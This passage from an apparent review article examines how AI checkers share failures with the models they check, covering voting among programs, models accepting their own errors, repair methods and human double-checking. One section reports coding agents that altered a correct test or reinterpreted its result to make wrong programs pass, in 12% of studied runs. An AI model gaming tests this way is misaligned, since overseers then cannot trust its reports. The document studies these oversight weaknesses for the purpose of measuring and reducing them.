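A Z of zero means the overlap matches chance. The average Z was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on tests with extreme inputs. These values are easier to interpret as correlations (φ). Z equals φ × √(T − 1), where T is the number of tests, so with ten tests an average Z of 2.04 corresponds to a φ of about 0.7. The problems had about twice as many extreme tests as ordinary ones, so 3.39 corresponds to a φ of just under 0.8. Most of the rise in Z therefore comes from the larger number of tests.

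These correlations cover only programs that failed at least one test, and they treat all tests as equally hard. The researchers separated ordinary tests from extreme ones to reduce differences in difficulty, but some tests within each group are surely harder than others. Part of the overlap may therefore come from test difficulty rather than shared mistakes.

Counting shared failures can also make programs look more independent than they are. On one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, yet most of them had the same flaw. They looked at totals, such as the size of a grid, and ignored how its contents were arranged.

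To find out what the overlap costs, the researchers let programs vote and calculated a measure they call redundancy effectiveness:

effectiveness = (reliability with voting − average reliability of one program) / (reliability if failures were independent − average reliability of one program)

Reliability here is the share of problems on which every test passes. Suppose single programs average 88%, voting reaches 90%, and independent failures would have allowed 93%. The vote has then achieved two of the five possible points, so its effectiveness is 0.4. The actual results were close to this example:

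| Programs voting | All combinations | All from one model | From different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.44 |

Going from three programs to five hardly changed effectiveness, and slightly reduced it when one model wrote all the programs. Using different models helped most. Changing the programming language helped less, and changing the prompt, such as by asking the model to be more creative, made almost no difference.

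The choice of models also mattered a great deal. GPT-OSS 120B and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least correlated failures and reached an effectiveness of 0.59 with three programs and 0.69 with five. The most reliable pairing, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1 mini, got 97% of problems completely right, but GPT-OSS alone got 98%. It therefore makes sense to test the best single model before combining models.

Both code studies found that separate models fail together and that voting still helps on average. They used small tasks with precise specifications. Nogueira and colleagues expect even less independence in ordinary software, where requirements are vaguer, but neither study tested this.

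### When two models give the same wrong answer

In the contest problems, two programs that failed the same test counted as a shared failure even if their outputs differed. That count can include errors that a checker would catch by working out its own answer and comparing it with the generator's. Such a checker flags any disagreement, so it misses an error only when both produce the same wrong answer.

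In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer. One of their datasets had answers from 71 models to 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. In a second dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

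Models chose the same wrong answer more often if they shared a developer or a basic architecture. More accurate models also did so more often, even when they had different developers. According to the fitted equation for the four-option questions, two models of average accuracy from different developers would choose the same wrong answer on about 60% of the questions they both missed. If both were one standard deviation more accurate, the figure would be about 74%.

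Random guessing is a weak baseline, because question writers deliberately include tempting wrong options. Mistakes in the answer key could also produce some of this pattern. If the key is wrong, two good models will agree on the right answer and both be marked wrong, and such questions make up a larger share of a model's marked errors when it makes few real ones. The finding is still a reason not to assume that the best models from two developers will catch each other's mistakes.

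Kim and colleagues also let one model grade the others by comparing their answers with its own. Every such judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had got wrong.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) introduces a measure of model similarity called chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA). Plain agreement is misleading because two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 80% of questions, even if they never make the same mistake. CAPA adjusts for accuracy and treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It also uses the probabilities that the models give to each option, so a narrow preference counts differently from a confident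 one. Goel and colleagues found that model judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, and that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable, as Kim and colleagues also found.

### Testing whether a model favours its own errors

Many checkers judge the answer they see without working out their own, which also makes measurement difficult. A checker that approves everything fails on exactly the cases the generator gets wrong, so φ is 1, but the same would be true with any other generator. To find out whether a checker is more likely to miss its own errors, the tester also needs errors from other models.

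Suppose model A accepts 60% of its own wrong answers and 40% of model B's. A may be worse at catching its own errors, or its errors may be harder to catch in general. Having B check the same answers helps distinguish the two. If B also accepts more of A's wrong answers than of its own, A's errors are probably harder to catch. If B accepts more of its own, both models are probably worse at catching their own errors.

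Jin and colleagues made this comparison with the six vision models that accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers about medical images. Every model judged the wrong answers of all six, without being told who had written them. There were 20,394 wrong answers and 122,364 verdicts. The researchers then fitted a statistical model with roughly this form:

log-odds of acceptance = checker's leniency + plausibility of the generator's errors + dataset + own-error effect

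The statistical model allows for some questions and answers being easier to accept than others. The own-error effect is the remaining increase in the odds of acceptance (the probability of acceptance divided by the probability of rejection) when the checker and the generator are the same model. It is an odds ratio, the factor by which the odds rise.

If a checker accepts 40% of other models' errors, its odds of accepting one are 40 to 60, or 0.67. An odds ratio of 2.32 raises those odds to 1.55, which is a probability of 1.55/2.55, or 61%. The last column below converts every model's odds ratio to a percentage in this way.

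| Checker | Odds ratio for its own errors (95% interval) | Own errors accepted, if it accepts 40% of others' |
|---|---|---|
| Lingshu 7B | 2.32 (2.06–2.62) | 61% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 2.37 (2.11–2.67) | 61% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 3.17 (2.81–3.58) | 68% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision 7B | 4.36 (3.63–5.25) | 74% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 5.38 (4.68–6.19) | 78% |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 8.53 (7.37–9.87) | 85% |

All six models show own-error dependence, meaning they are more likely to accept a wrong answer if they produced it themselves. The checks ran in fresh contexts with the author hidden, so commitment to an earlier answer or a label naming the author can't explain this. Other possible explanations include misreading the image in the same way both when answering and when checking, and preferring familiar wording. This experiment can't distinguish between them.

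The percentages in the table are only a guide, because they are converted from odds for the same question and answer, and this conversion tends to exaggerate the difference in overall rates. In a smaller experiment, the models accepted their own errors 6 to 36 percentage points more often than other models' errors. MedGemma, which has the highest odds ratio in the table, had a difference of only 13 points.

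That smaller experiment used equal numbers of right and wrong answers to test whether models simply prefer their own answers. They did, even when the answers were right, but the preference was on average 7.1 points stronger for wrong answers (95% interval 2.2 to 12.0). The results varied widely between models, and the extra preference for wrong answers was not significant for any single model after correction for multiple tests. That may be because each checker saw only 100 of its own errors.

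There is therefore strong evidence that these models accept more of their own errors, but weaker evidence that the cause is specific to errors. A builder who cares about false acceptances has the same problem either way. The models are all small, so their odds ratios shouldn't be applied to frontier systems. However, GPT-5.4 also did worst on its own outputs in another test on medical images.

### Better generators make errors that are harder to catch

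The plausibility of a generator's errors is worth measuring separately, because it changes with each new model. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then judge one another's solutions. The models were GPT-4o and 14 open-weight models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

Errors by stronger generators were much harder to catch. When Qwen2.5 72B checked mathematics, it rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3 32B. Some of this gap might come from similarities between the two Qwen models, which share a developer, but nearly all the checkers had more trouble with stronger generators.

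Weak models often contradict themselves or make obvious mistakes, which a checker can detect without solving the problem. A strong model is more likely to overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from there. Its final solution looks sound, as with the 308 mg dose that was calculated correctly from the wrong weight.

Zhou and colleagues defined a problem's difficulty by how often the 15 models solved it. On harder problems, checkers rejected more right answers, often because they had worked out a wrong answer themselves and compared the solution with that. The share of wrong answers they accepted showed no clear trend. A problem that is hard to solve therefore doesn't necessarily produce errors that are hard to detect, so a tester who controls for difficulty should consider both kinds of difficulty.

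*Hard2Verify* tested newer models on mistakes they had made naturally. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote solutions to problems from recent mathematics olympiads. Mathematicians spent over 500 hours marking 1,860 steps in 200 solutions, and found 780 of the steps wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 was the weakest of the three at solving the problems, and all three models caught its errors most easily. The mixed results on self-checking fit this pattern, since the two stronger checkers, GPT-5 and Gemini, both had the most trouble catching Gemini's errors.

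Weak checkers failed by approving nearly every step. Llama 3.3 70B caught only about 10% of the wrong steps, GPT-4.1 about 14% and Claude Sonnet 4 about 44%, while GPT-5 caught at least 79%. These figures are calculated from the paper's averages of the rates for right and wrong steps.

The researchers also found that models were right more often when judging their own steps than when writing them, and took this as a sign that checking is easier than solving. This result is weaker than it sounds, because a checker can match the solver's accuracy without catching any errors. If 60% of a solution's steps are right, a checker that approves every step gives the correct verdict on 60% of them.

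### A protocol for measuring shared failures

Builders and assessors can adapt these methods to their own systems. The steps below require a generator that makes some errors and at least one other model for comparison.

1. **Get the right answers from outside the system.** They can come from an answer key, an expert or a physical measurement, such as the scale's log in the hospital. Another model's opinion won't do, since it may contain the same mistake. A model can help to match differently worded answers to a key, as it did for Jin and colleagues, but a person should check a sample of the matches. An expert agreed with theirs on 98 of 100.

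2. **Collect errors that the generator really made.** Planted errors are no substitute, since they are often easier to notice. The sample must include outputs that the checker approved. A hospital that reviews only the flagged doses will never see a false acceptance.

3. **Fill in a cross-table of generators and checkers.** Each checker judges each generator's errors, with the same prompt, in a fresh context and with the author hidden. The comparison model should be about as capable as the generator, because a weak model's errors would make any checker look good. The checkers should judge right answers too, so that a stricter checker doesn't pass for a more perceptive one. If the system will run its check in the same conversation, the tester should measure that version as well.

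4. **Control for difficulty.** The simplest way is to compare errors on questions that both generators got wrong. With more data, a statistical model like the one for medical images can use all the questions. The adjusted figure helps to find the cause of the failures, but the risk to users depends on the unadjusted false-acceptance rate, since an error on a hard case does as much damage as any other.

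5. **Collect enough errors.** What counts is the number of wrong answers, not the number of answers. If a checker accepts 6 of 20 errors, the 95% interval for its false-acceptance rate runs from about 15% to 52%. For 30 of 100 it is about 22% to 40%, and for 120 of 400 about 26% to 35%. A generator that is wrong 5% of the time must produce about 2,000 outputs to yield 100 errors, and someone has to label them all.

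Comparing two error-acceptance rates takes more data than estimating one. If a checker accepts 50% of its own errors and 40% of other errors, a tester needs nearly 400 errors of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Errors that share a cause provide less information than separate ones, so the tester should group them before calculating an interval. For example, fifty wrong doses from one misread layout are closer to one error than to fifty, and the wrong steps in an olympiad solution often follow from a single earlier mistake.

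If the checker passes none of the errors in the sample, its false-acceptance rate may still be well above zero. With no acceptances among n errors, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is about 3/n, so a checker that catches all 60 errors in a sample could still have a rate of 5%. The measurement also applies only to the pair of models tested. When the developer replaces the generator with a stronger one, the total number of errors will probably fall, but the checker may miss a larger share of those that remain.

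## Making a check more independent

If a checker passes too many of the generator's errors, a builder can reduce what the two have in common. The hospital could hide the first answer from the checker, give it access to the ward scale's log, switch to another developer's model, or use ordinary code for part of the check. Each change removes only some causes of shared failure.

### Solving the problem again

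A checker that is shown an answer, such as "308 mg", may simply accept it. Jin and colleagues found a clear case of this in Phi-4 Multimodal, one of the six small vision models they tested. After the model had accepted 255 answers to questions about medical images, they proposed a different answer to each question. The model also accepted the new answer in 187 cases. When one answer was yes and the other no, it accepted both in 63 of 68 cases.

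Comparing the model's answer with a second one, produced in a fresh context with the first hidden, worked badly as a check. When the first answer was wrong, the second repeated the error or gave a compatible one in 79.0% of cases. Of 1,503 new attempts at questions the models had got wrong, only 125 (8.3%) were right. Hiding the answer stops the model from agreeing with it automatically, but the same weights still process the same image.

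Marking the relevant region of the image or cropping the image to it didn't reliably improve the models' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones either.

A fact that decided between the possible answers did help. On 40 images, five models judged claims about whether a structure lay left or right of the centre, or above or below it. They gave the right verdict in 48.3% of attempts, counting unclear replies as failures. This rose to 57.3% when the prompt included the structure's true position along the axis the claim was about, but was only 44.3% when the prompt gave its position along the other axis. Even 57.3% is poor, since the prompt then contained everything needed to settle the question.

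### Turning a disagreement into a measurement

Jin and colleagues built their repair, MirageCheck, around finding such a deciding fact. Suppose a model has looked at a scan, answered that the left kidney has a cyst, and accepted that answer in an ordinary self-check. MirageCheck then works as follows:

1. **Contrast.** The model answers the question again without seeing its first answer, and this time says the right kidney. A text-only step then receives both answers, without the image, and writes a neutral question that would decide between them, such as which side of the scan the cyst is on.
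2. **Measure.** A fresh context receives the image and the neutral question, but neither answer. It writes down what it sees.
3. **Bind.** Another step receives this observation and the two answers in random order, without the image or any sign of which answer came first. It picks the answer that the observation supports. If that is the original answer, the acceptance stands. Otherwise the system withdraws it.

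The second answer only helps the system find something to look for. It doesn't count as a vote, because it repeats the first error so often that its vote would be worth little. Hiding the answers during the measurement also matters, since showing them then raised the false-acceptance rate by 3 percentage points in a test on one dataset.

In a preliminary test, the researchers applied the idea when the first and second answers disagreed. It withdrew acceptance from 2,809 wrong answers (23.9% of the false acceptances) and 1,064 right ones (12.1% of the correct acceptances). Nearly three quarters of the withdrawals were therefore justified, but 76.1% of the false acceptances remained.

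The full method, MirageCheck, did better, accepting 44.8% of wrong answers on average across the six models. The ordinary self-check accepted 71.0%, and the best existing method, in which the model describes the image before it sees the answer it must judge, accepted 59.4%. The paper reports a 14.6-point improvement over the best existing method, but its averages by dataset imply a larger one of about 19 points.

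Some of the improvement comes from rejecting more answers of every kind. The results for one dataset, PMC-VQA, show how much:

| Check | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-check | 72.5% | 14.8% |
| Self-check, with some acceptances withdrawn at random | 66.3% | 23.1% |
| Self-check, with acceptances withdrawn if a second answer differed | 64.9% | 18.7% |
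| MirageCheck | 40.3% | 31.4% |

MirageCheck is clearly better than random rejection, but it rejects twice as many right answers as the ordinary check. If a model answered 30% of such questions correctly, about a third of the answers accepted by the ordinary check would be right, compared with 42% of those accepted by MirageCheck. On MedXpert-QA, a set of expert-level questions, MirageCheck was no better overall than the ordinary check, and both were close to guessing.

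MirageCheck also needs about nine model requests per answer. To test whether any nine requests would do as well, the researchers compared it with nine ordinary verdicts and with nine new solutions. Both alternatives accepted far more wrong answers. However, the researchers ran both alternatives at temperature zero, which makes the model choose its most probable token almost every time. The nine results in each set were therefore probably nearly identical, and a more varied set might have done better.

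Every step still uses the same weights. By convention, a CT scan shows the patient's left side on the right of the image. A model that has this backwards could locate the cyst correctly in the image and still choose the wrong kidney.

### Sending the checker back to the files

*VeriHarness* applies a similar idea to larger models and longer tasks. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 produced reports, spreadsheets and code from folders of documents. Each model made ten attempts at every task, then checked its own attempts with access to the original files and to tools for searching them and recalculating figures.

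The paper gives four reasons why a model might find its own errors. Making several attempts turns up alternatives that a single attempt misses. A checker can concentrate on one claim, whereas the generator had to produce the whole document. The checker can look up the evidence that would settle that claim. It can also use a library of written instructions for catching common mistakes, such as checking that a growth rate covers the years in its label.

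Comparing the attempts without the files isn't enough. The researchers examined 1,692 claims from Claude Opus 4.8's work on APEX-Agents, a set of tasks from banking, law and consulting. All ten attempts agreed on 917 claims, and 34% of the agreed values were wrong. When the attempts disagreed, at least one was right on 74% of the claims, but the most common value was right on only 47%. A majority vote would therefore miss many correct answers that the model had produced.

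The system therefore runs two investigations in separate contexts. One looks for evidence to settle the disagreements, and the other looks for evidence against whatever all the attempts agree on. In the paper's worked example, two attempts take a company's revenue from a draft report and give 100 million, while a third uses the final report and gives 120 million. The first investigation finds that the final report replaced the draft. All three attempts give the figure in dollars, so comparing them would not reveal that the currency is wrong. The second investigation checks the source and finds that the figure is in euros. The system then weighs both sets of findings in a third context and corrects the report.

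Across five benchmarks, compared with a single attempt, the average score rose by 6.2 points for Gemini and 6.4 for Claude. Majority voting raised it by less than one point. A simpler checker with the same files and tools, but without the two investigations or the written instructions, raised it by about 3.5 points with either model. About half of the improvement therefore seems to come from access to evidence, and the rest from knowing where to look.

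Shared errors remained the hardest to find. In the second investigation, the model never objected to a correct claim that all ten attempts shared, but it also missed many wrong ones. In about 70% of those misses, it had checked a correct intermediate result, but the mistake was in a later step. The researchers also let the model write new instructions for itself, using graded examples of its failures. On two benchmarks, the new instructions came to include a warning not to treat a recalculation that matches the earlier attempts as confirmation.

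Checking the ten attempts and choosing one cost $1.44 per task with Gemini and $3.92 with Claude, and applying the corrections cost about three times as much. Producing the attempts probably costs more than either step. The researchers spent over $100,000 on about 26,000 attempts, or roughly $4 each, so ten would cost about $40. A developer who can afford only one attempt can still look for evidence in the files, but won't have disagreements between attempts to show where to start.

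### Using a different model

A checking model with different weights may lack the tendency that caused the error. It helps more when the two models' mistakes overlap less.

Suppose a hospital's model has made 100 dosing errors. Its own check passes 60 of them, and a second model passes 40. The hospital gives a dose only if both approve it. If the two checks fail independently, 24 errors get through. If the second model's 40 are all among the first model's 60, then 40 get through, and the model's own check has added nothing. In the best case, no error passes both. The hospital also has to count false rejections, because if each check rejects 10% of correct doses, the pair will reject between 10% and 20% of them.

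The most promising results come from *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026), which used 17 programming tasks in the finite element method. Engineers use this method to calculate how a structure bends or vibrates by dividing it into small pieces. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra wrote the program and Claude Fable 5.1 tested it. The tester received the task description and could run the program, but could not read its source code. It wrote its own tests, described any failures to the coder, and decided when to submit the program.

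The researchers estimated how often three attempts at a task would all succeed. The estimate was 68.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 79.4% for Claude Fable 5.1 when the model wrote each program in one go, without running it. It was 88.8% with GPT-6 Astra as coder and Claude Fable 5.1 as tester, and 84.7% with the roles reversed.

In one of the reversed runs, Claude Fable 5.1's first program reproduced a known solution almost perfectly. GPT-6 Astra then tested it on other shapes and loads and found several failures. One test moved the whole boundary by the same amount, which should move every interior point by that amount too, but one point ended up in the wrong place. Claude traced this error to an incorrect derivative, and the corrected program passed the independent evaluation.

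It is hard to know how much of the gain came from using two different models, because the pair could also run code, revise it many times, and use more computation than a single answer required. The experiment did not include a pair made of two copies of GPT-6 Astra, which would have isolated the effect of changing the model. Hamdi and colleagues call the experiment exploratory and recommend a comparison with equal computation.

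The tester also made mistakes. It approved all 170 programs in the two arrangements, but 16 of them (9%) failed the independent evaluation. Both models worked from the same task description, so an error or ambiguity in it could mislead them in the same way.

### Running code and checking equations

Running a program gives a model evidence that rereading cannot, because the computer executes the code as written, even where that differs from what the model intended. In the same study, DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote correct programs in 32.9% of attempts without running them and in 65.9% when it could run and revise them. The benefit varied widely. When GPT-5.6 Luna could run and revise its programs, it was more likely to succeed at least once in three attempts, but no more likely to succeed in all three.

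Software can also check individual steps while a model is still reasoning. *Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026) describes a small program that finds equations in the model's text and passes each one to a computer algebra system, which calculates both sides. If an equation contains variables, the system tries several values for them. When the two sides differ, the program deletes whatever the model wrote after the faulty step and adds a sentence that begins with "Wait", gives the two conflicting values, and states that the step needs redoing. The model continues from there.

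The researchers tested this on 2,700 problems in symbolic mathematics, with five attempts at each:

| Model | Correct without the check | Correct with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 23.4% | 24.8% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 45.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3 30B | 62.4% | 68.0% |

Each check took about 25 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, and the models wrote only 6–7% more text. This takes far less computation than asking another model. The gains were limited because detecting an error doesn't correct it. Depending on the model, the program found a false equation in 22–72% of the answers that were wrong without the check. When it intervened, 21–51% of those answers came out right.

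Some of the gain may come from the interruption itself. Adding the word "Wait" after an error is known to help models without reasoning training, even when it comes with no information. The experiment compared only checked and unchecked answers, so it can't separate this effect from the value of the equation check. With Qwen3 30B, the program interrupted 53% of answers, although only 38% were wrong without it, so it must have interrupted many solutions that would have ended correctly. Interrupting equally often at random would show how much the equation check contributes.

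The program tests each equation in isolation. If the hospital's model writes 154 × 2 = 308, the equation passes because the arithmetic is right, whether or not it fits the problem. Elimelech and colleagues say that misreadings, poor strategies and false premises can go undetected. The check can also reject a correct step that depends on an assumption. For example, √(x² + 2x + 1) = x + 1 is true if x is positive, but it fails the check if the program tries x = −3, because the two sides are then 2 and −2. The program tries only some values, so passing the check doesn't prove an equation.

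### What a formal proof settles

Mathematicians can get a much stronger guarantee by writing a proof for a proof assistant such as Lean, a program with its own precise language for statements and proofs. Its small central kernel applies fixed rules to check that every step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier results. The kernel has no learned weights and doesn't use the explanation around the proof, so fluent wording can't make it accept a mistaken argument. If a model habitually confuses a theorem with its converse, the kernel will still reject any step that depends on that confusion.

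Because the kernel is small, people can inspect it line by line, or write another one from scratch and compare the results. The software that finds the proof can be huge and unreliable. Nobody has to trust the model that wrote a proof, because the kernel rejects bad ones. However, someone must spell out every step, including those that a mathematician would skip. The kernel will reject a sound argument with a gap in it, so the lack of a formal proof is only weak evidence that a result is false.

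The kernel guarantees only the formal statement, which may differ from the problem someone wanted to solve. In Lean's natural numbers, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0, because there are no negative natural numbers. A writer who forgets this may state a different theorem from the one intended. Contradictory assumptions are worse, because any conclusion follows from them. The kernel would also correctly certify that a patient who weighs 154 kg needs 308 mg at 2 mg per kilogram, even if the actual patient has a different weight.

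If the same model translates a problem into a formal statement and proves that statement, the proof can be correct even though the model misread the problem. A person still has to compare the formal statement and its definitions with the original problem, though this is usually much less work than checking the proof. It helps to try the statement on small cases with known answers and to prove that at least one example satisfies all the assumptions. A mathematician who hasn't seen the original problem can also put the formal statement into ordinary words for someone else to compare with the original.

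In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof could contain errors. When a manuscript has a Lean proof, a reviewer can concentrate on whether the formal theorem is the one stated in the text, rather than having to check the whole argument.

### When the test is wrong

A test is unreliable if its expected result is wrong. Hamdi and colleagues examined 249 runs in which an agent could write and run its own tests but still submitted a wrong program. In 71 of them (28.5%), the program and the calculation meant to check it shared an error or an unverified assumption.

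One of these cases involved a program for calculating the stress in a metal that hardens as it deforms. Kimi K3 misunderstood one of the numbers describing the material and used the same misunderstanding to calculate the tests' expected results. The program passed those tests but failed four of the five independent checks.

For example, engineers can describe hardening by how steeply the stress rises with the total deformation, or with only the part that remains after the load is removed. For a metal with a stiffness of 200 gigapascals (GPa), 40 GPa by the first definition is equivalent to 50 GPa by the second. A program that uses the 50 GPa value with the total deformation will calculate a stress that rises too steeply, and a test that makes the same mistake will not catch the error.

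Sometimes the agent overruled a correct test. In another hardening task, Kimi K3 replaced a test's correct expected stress with a calculation that matched its own wrong output. In 30 runs (12.0%), the agent changed a test or reinterpreted its result instead of correcting the program. A developer can prevent some of these cases by not letting the agent that writes the program edit the tests.

Tests that covered too few situations were a more common problem than shared assumptions, appearing in 73.1% of the runs. In 70.3%, the agent relied on general properties, such as symmetry, that a wrong program can also have. A run could belong to several categories. Language models assigned these labels. The three initial judges agreed completely on only 104 of the 249 runs, and GPT-6 Astra decided the rest, so the percentages are approximate. They also describe only failures, so they don't show how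 often the agents' tests caught an error in time.

Tests from outside the system can be wrong too. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems, each with tests that decide whether a solution is correct. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set) had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. The rate among the other problems could be much lower, because OpenAI chose the audited problems for their high failure rate.

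These faults cause false rejections, so they make models look worse than they are. In a working system, an agent that trusts a faulty test may also keep changing a correct program until it passes. When a program and an independent test disagree, the developer should first find out which one is wrong.

One way to check a test is to run it on programs known to be correct or faulty. Hamdi and colleagues did this in a separate experiment, counting a test as successful only if it accepted a correct program and rejected the faulty ones chosen for it. GPT-6 Astra's tests succeeded 82.6% of the time. Claude Fable 5.1 was the best of the 15 models at writing programs in one go, but only 49.9% of its tests succeeded.

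A correct program is more useful than a faulty one for finding a shared assumption. Kimi K3's tests could have rejected any number of faulty programs and still been based on its misreading of the material. But they would probably also have rejected a correct program, so a single worked example from an engineering textbook might have exposed the mistake.

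## When evidence about human cross-checking applies to AI

Hospitals were trying to make checks independent long before language models existed. Many require a second nurse to check certain drugs before a patient receives them. This practice is a reason to expect fewer mistakes from two models, or from one model that checks twice, only if the second nurse actually prevents errors, and for a reason that also applies to models.

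### How much a second nurse helps

Double-checking medication is common, but the evidence for it is surprisingly thin. In *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), Koyama and colleagues found 13 studies and rated only three as good. Two of those three measured whether double-checking reduces errors. In a Finnish hospital, the odds of an error were 56% lower when nurses double-checked, but those nurses may also have been more careful in other ways.

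The other good study gave 43 pairs of nurses a simulated patient and planted a wrong dose and a wrong drug. Of the pairs told to double-check, 33% caught the wrong dose and 100% caught the wrong drug, compared with 9% and 54% of the other pairs. The groups were so small that the difference for the wrong dose could be due to chance, and the two groups also handled different drugs.

*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that high-quality evidence that double-checking benefits patients is still lacking. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, accepts that good studies are scarce but defends independent checks where hospitals use them judiciously.

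Nurses seldom double-check medication independently. In 2016, observers at a children's hospital in Sydney watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required nurses to double-check 3,563 of these doses without sharing details that could influence the result. Nurses checked most of these doses in pairs, but only 36 of the checks (1.0%) were independent. For 92.5% of these doses, one nurse primed the other, for instance by naming the drug before the second nurse had looked at it.

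There were 72 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 per 100 without one. The definition of an error was broad and included departures from hospital policy. After adjustment for differences between nurses, patients and wards, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the 95% interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. Primed checks therefore had no clear benefit, and the 36 independent checks were too few to show whether independent checking works.

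Where the policy made double-checking optional, nurses double-checked 416 of 1,577 doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses. Perhaps they asked for help when they were unsure, which is when help is most useful. Less experienced nurses asked more often, which fits that explanation. But nurses who choose to check may also be more careful in general.

A second check can also fail when it covers the step that contains the error. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that nurses could still have caught at the double-check, all of which reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses had checked the incorrect step and approved it.

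Zhao and colleagues mention several reasons why human checks weaken. Nurses are short of time, each may rely on the other to be careful, and a junior nurse may hesitate to question a senior one.

### How nuclear engineers allow for dependence

Nuclear engineers have used numerical estimates of this problem since 1983. The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) estimates how likely people are to make mistakes in a sequence of tasks. The analyst picks one of five levels of dependence between two tasks, based on how close they are in function, place and time. The higher the level, the more a failure in the first task raises the estimated probability of failure in the second.

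*Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) gives the formulas. For a checker, k is the share of errors it would miss if it were independent of the generator. The last two columns show how often it misses an error that the generator has made.

| Dependence | Formula | Miss rate if k is 10% | Miss rate if k is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 10% | 0.1% |
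| Low | (1 + 19k)/20 | 14.5% | 5.1% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k)/7 | 22.9% | 14.4% |
| High | (1 + k)/2 | 55% | 50% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 100% |

Dependence between checks weakens good checkers the most. Lowering a checker's independent miss rate from 10% to 0.1% reduces the errors it misses by a factor of 100 if the checks are independent, but only by a factor of about three at low dependence, and hardly at all at high dependence.

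All five formulas have the same form:

miss rate after a failure = a + (1 − a)k

The degree of dependence, a, is 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. When the generator and checker fail equally often, a equals φ, the correlation between their failures.

The equation's form is sound, but its values are guesses. Yang and Park note that the THERP handbook gave no documented basis for them and recommended revising them when data became available. Engineers have used them unchanged for more than four decades.

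Yang and Park began to estimate a from the mistakes of student operators who were starting up a simulated reactor. Their estimates for eight pairs of actions ranged from 20% to 100%. Each estimate rests on one or two students who failed both actions, and one of the two values of 100% comes from a single student. The actions in each pair were also consecutive and performed by the same operator, so the estimates reflect one person's run of mistakes more than how well one person checks another.

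### Asking the same person twice

In 2008, Edward Vul and Harold Pashler tested whether people can improve on their own estimates. They asked questions such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. Some participants then had to give a second, different guess immediately, while others gave theirs three weeks later.

Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring the crowd within again*, recalculated the results from the original data. They measured accuracy by squaring each guess's error and averaging the squares:

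| Second guess | Error of first guess | Error of second guess | Error of their average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 555 | 638 | 508 |
| After three weeks | 542 | 610 | 447 |

The second guess was worse than the first in both groups, but averaging the two reduced the error by 8% in the immediate group and 18% in the delayed one. Earlier attempts to replicate the immediate effect had mixed results. Steegen and colleagues registered their plan in advance, used a larger sample for the immediate condition, and found that averaging helped both with and without the delay.

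The gain is small because a person's two guesses tend to be wrong in the same direction. Suppose n estimates each have an error variance of σ², and any two errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

The average of m independent estimates has a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of estimates:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The figures in the table imply a ρ of about 0.7 for immediate guesses and 0.55 after three weeks, if ρ includes any bias the guesses share. Two guesses from one person were therefore worth about 1.2 independent guesses in the first case and 1.3 in the second. Because m can't exceed 1/ρ, any number of guesses from one person would be worth less than two independent ones at these correlations.

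Van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, found much the same limit outside the laboratory. According to the press release *Averaging the wisdom of crowds* (2017), the average of many estimates from one person hardly ever beats the average of two estimates from different people.

### Judging one's own argument as a stranger's

Estimates leave out an important part of checking, which is judging reasons. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2015), Trouche, Johansson and colleagues gave 237 people five short logic problems. For each problem, people chose one of five answers and wrote an argument for it. They then saw each problem again, alongside their earlier answer and someone else's answer and argument, and could change their minds.

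On one problem, the researchers secretly presented each participant's own answer and argument as a stranger's, and a different answer as the participant's own. Among those who didn't notice the swap, 56% rejected the argument they had written a few minutes earlier. They rejected 66% of their arguments for wrong answers and 41% of those for right ones. In a second experiment, the figures were 69% and 43%.

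The second experiment also measured how critical people were while writing. Participants gave a quick answer, then wrote an argument for it and had a chance to change their answer. They changed 17% of their wrong answers and 13% of their right ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People were better at telling their good arguments from their bad ones when they thought someone else had written them.

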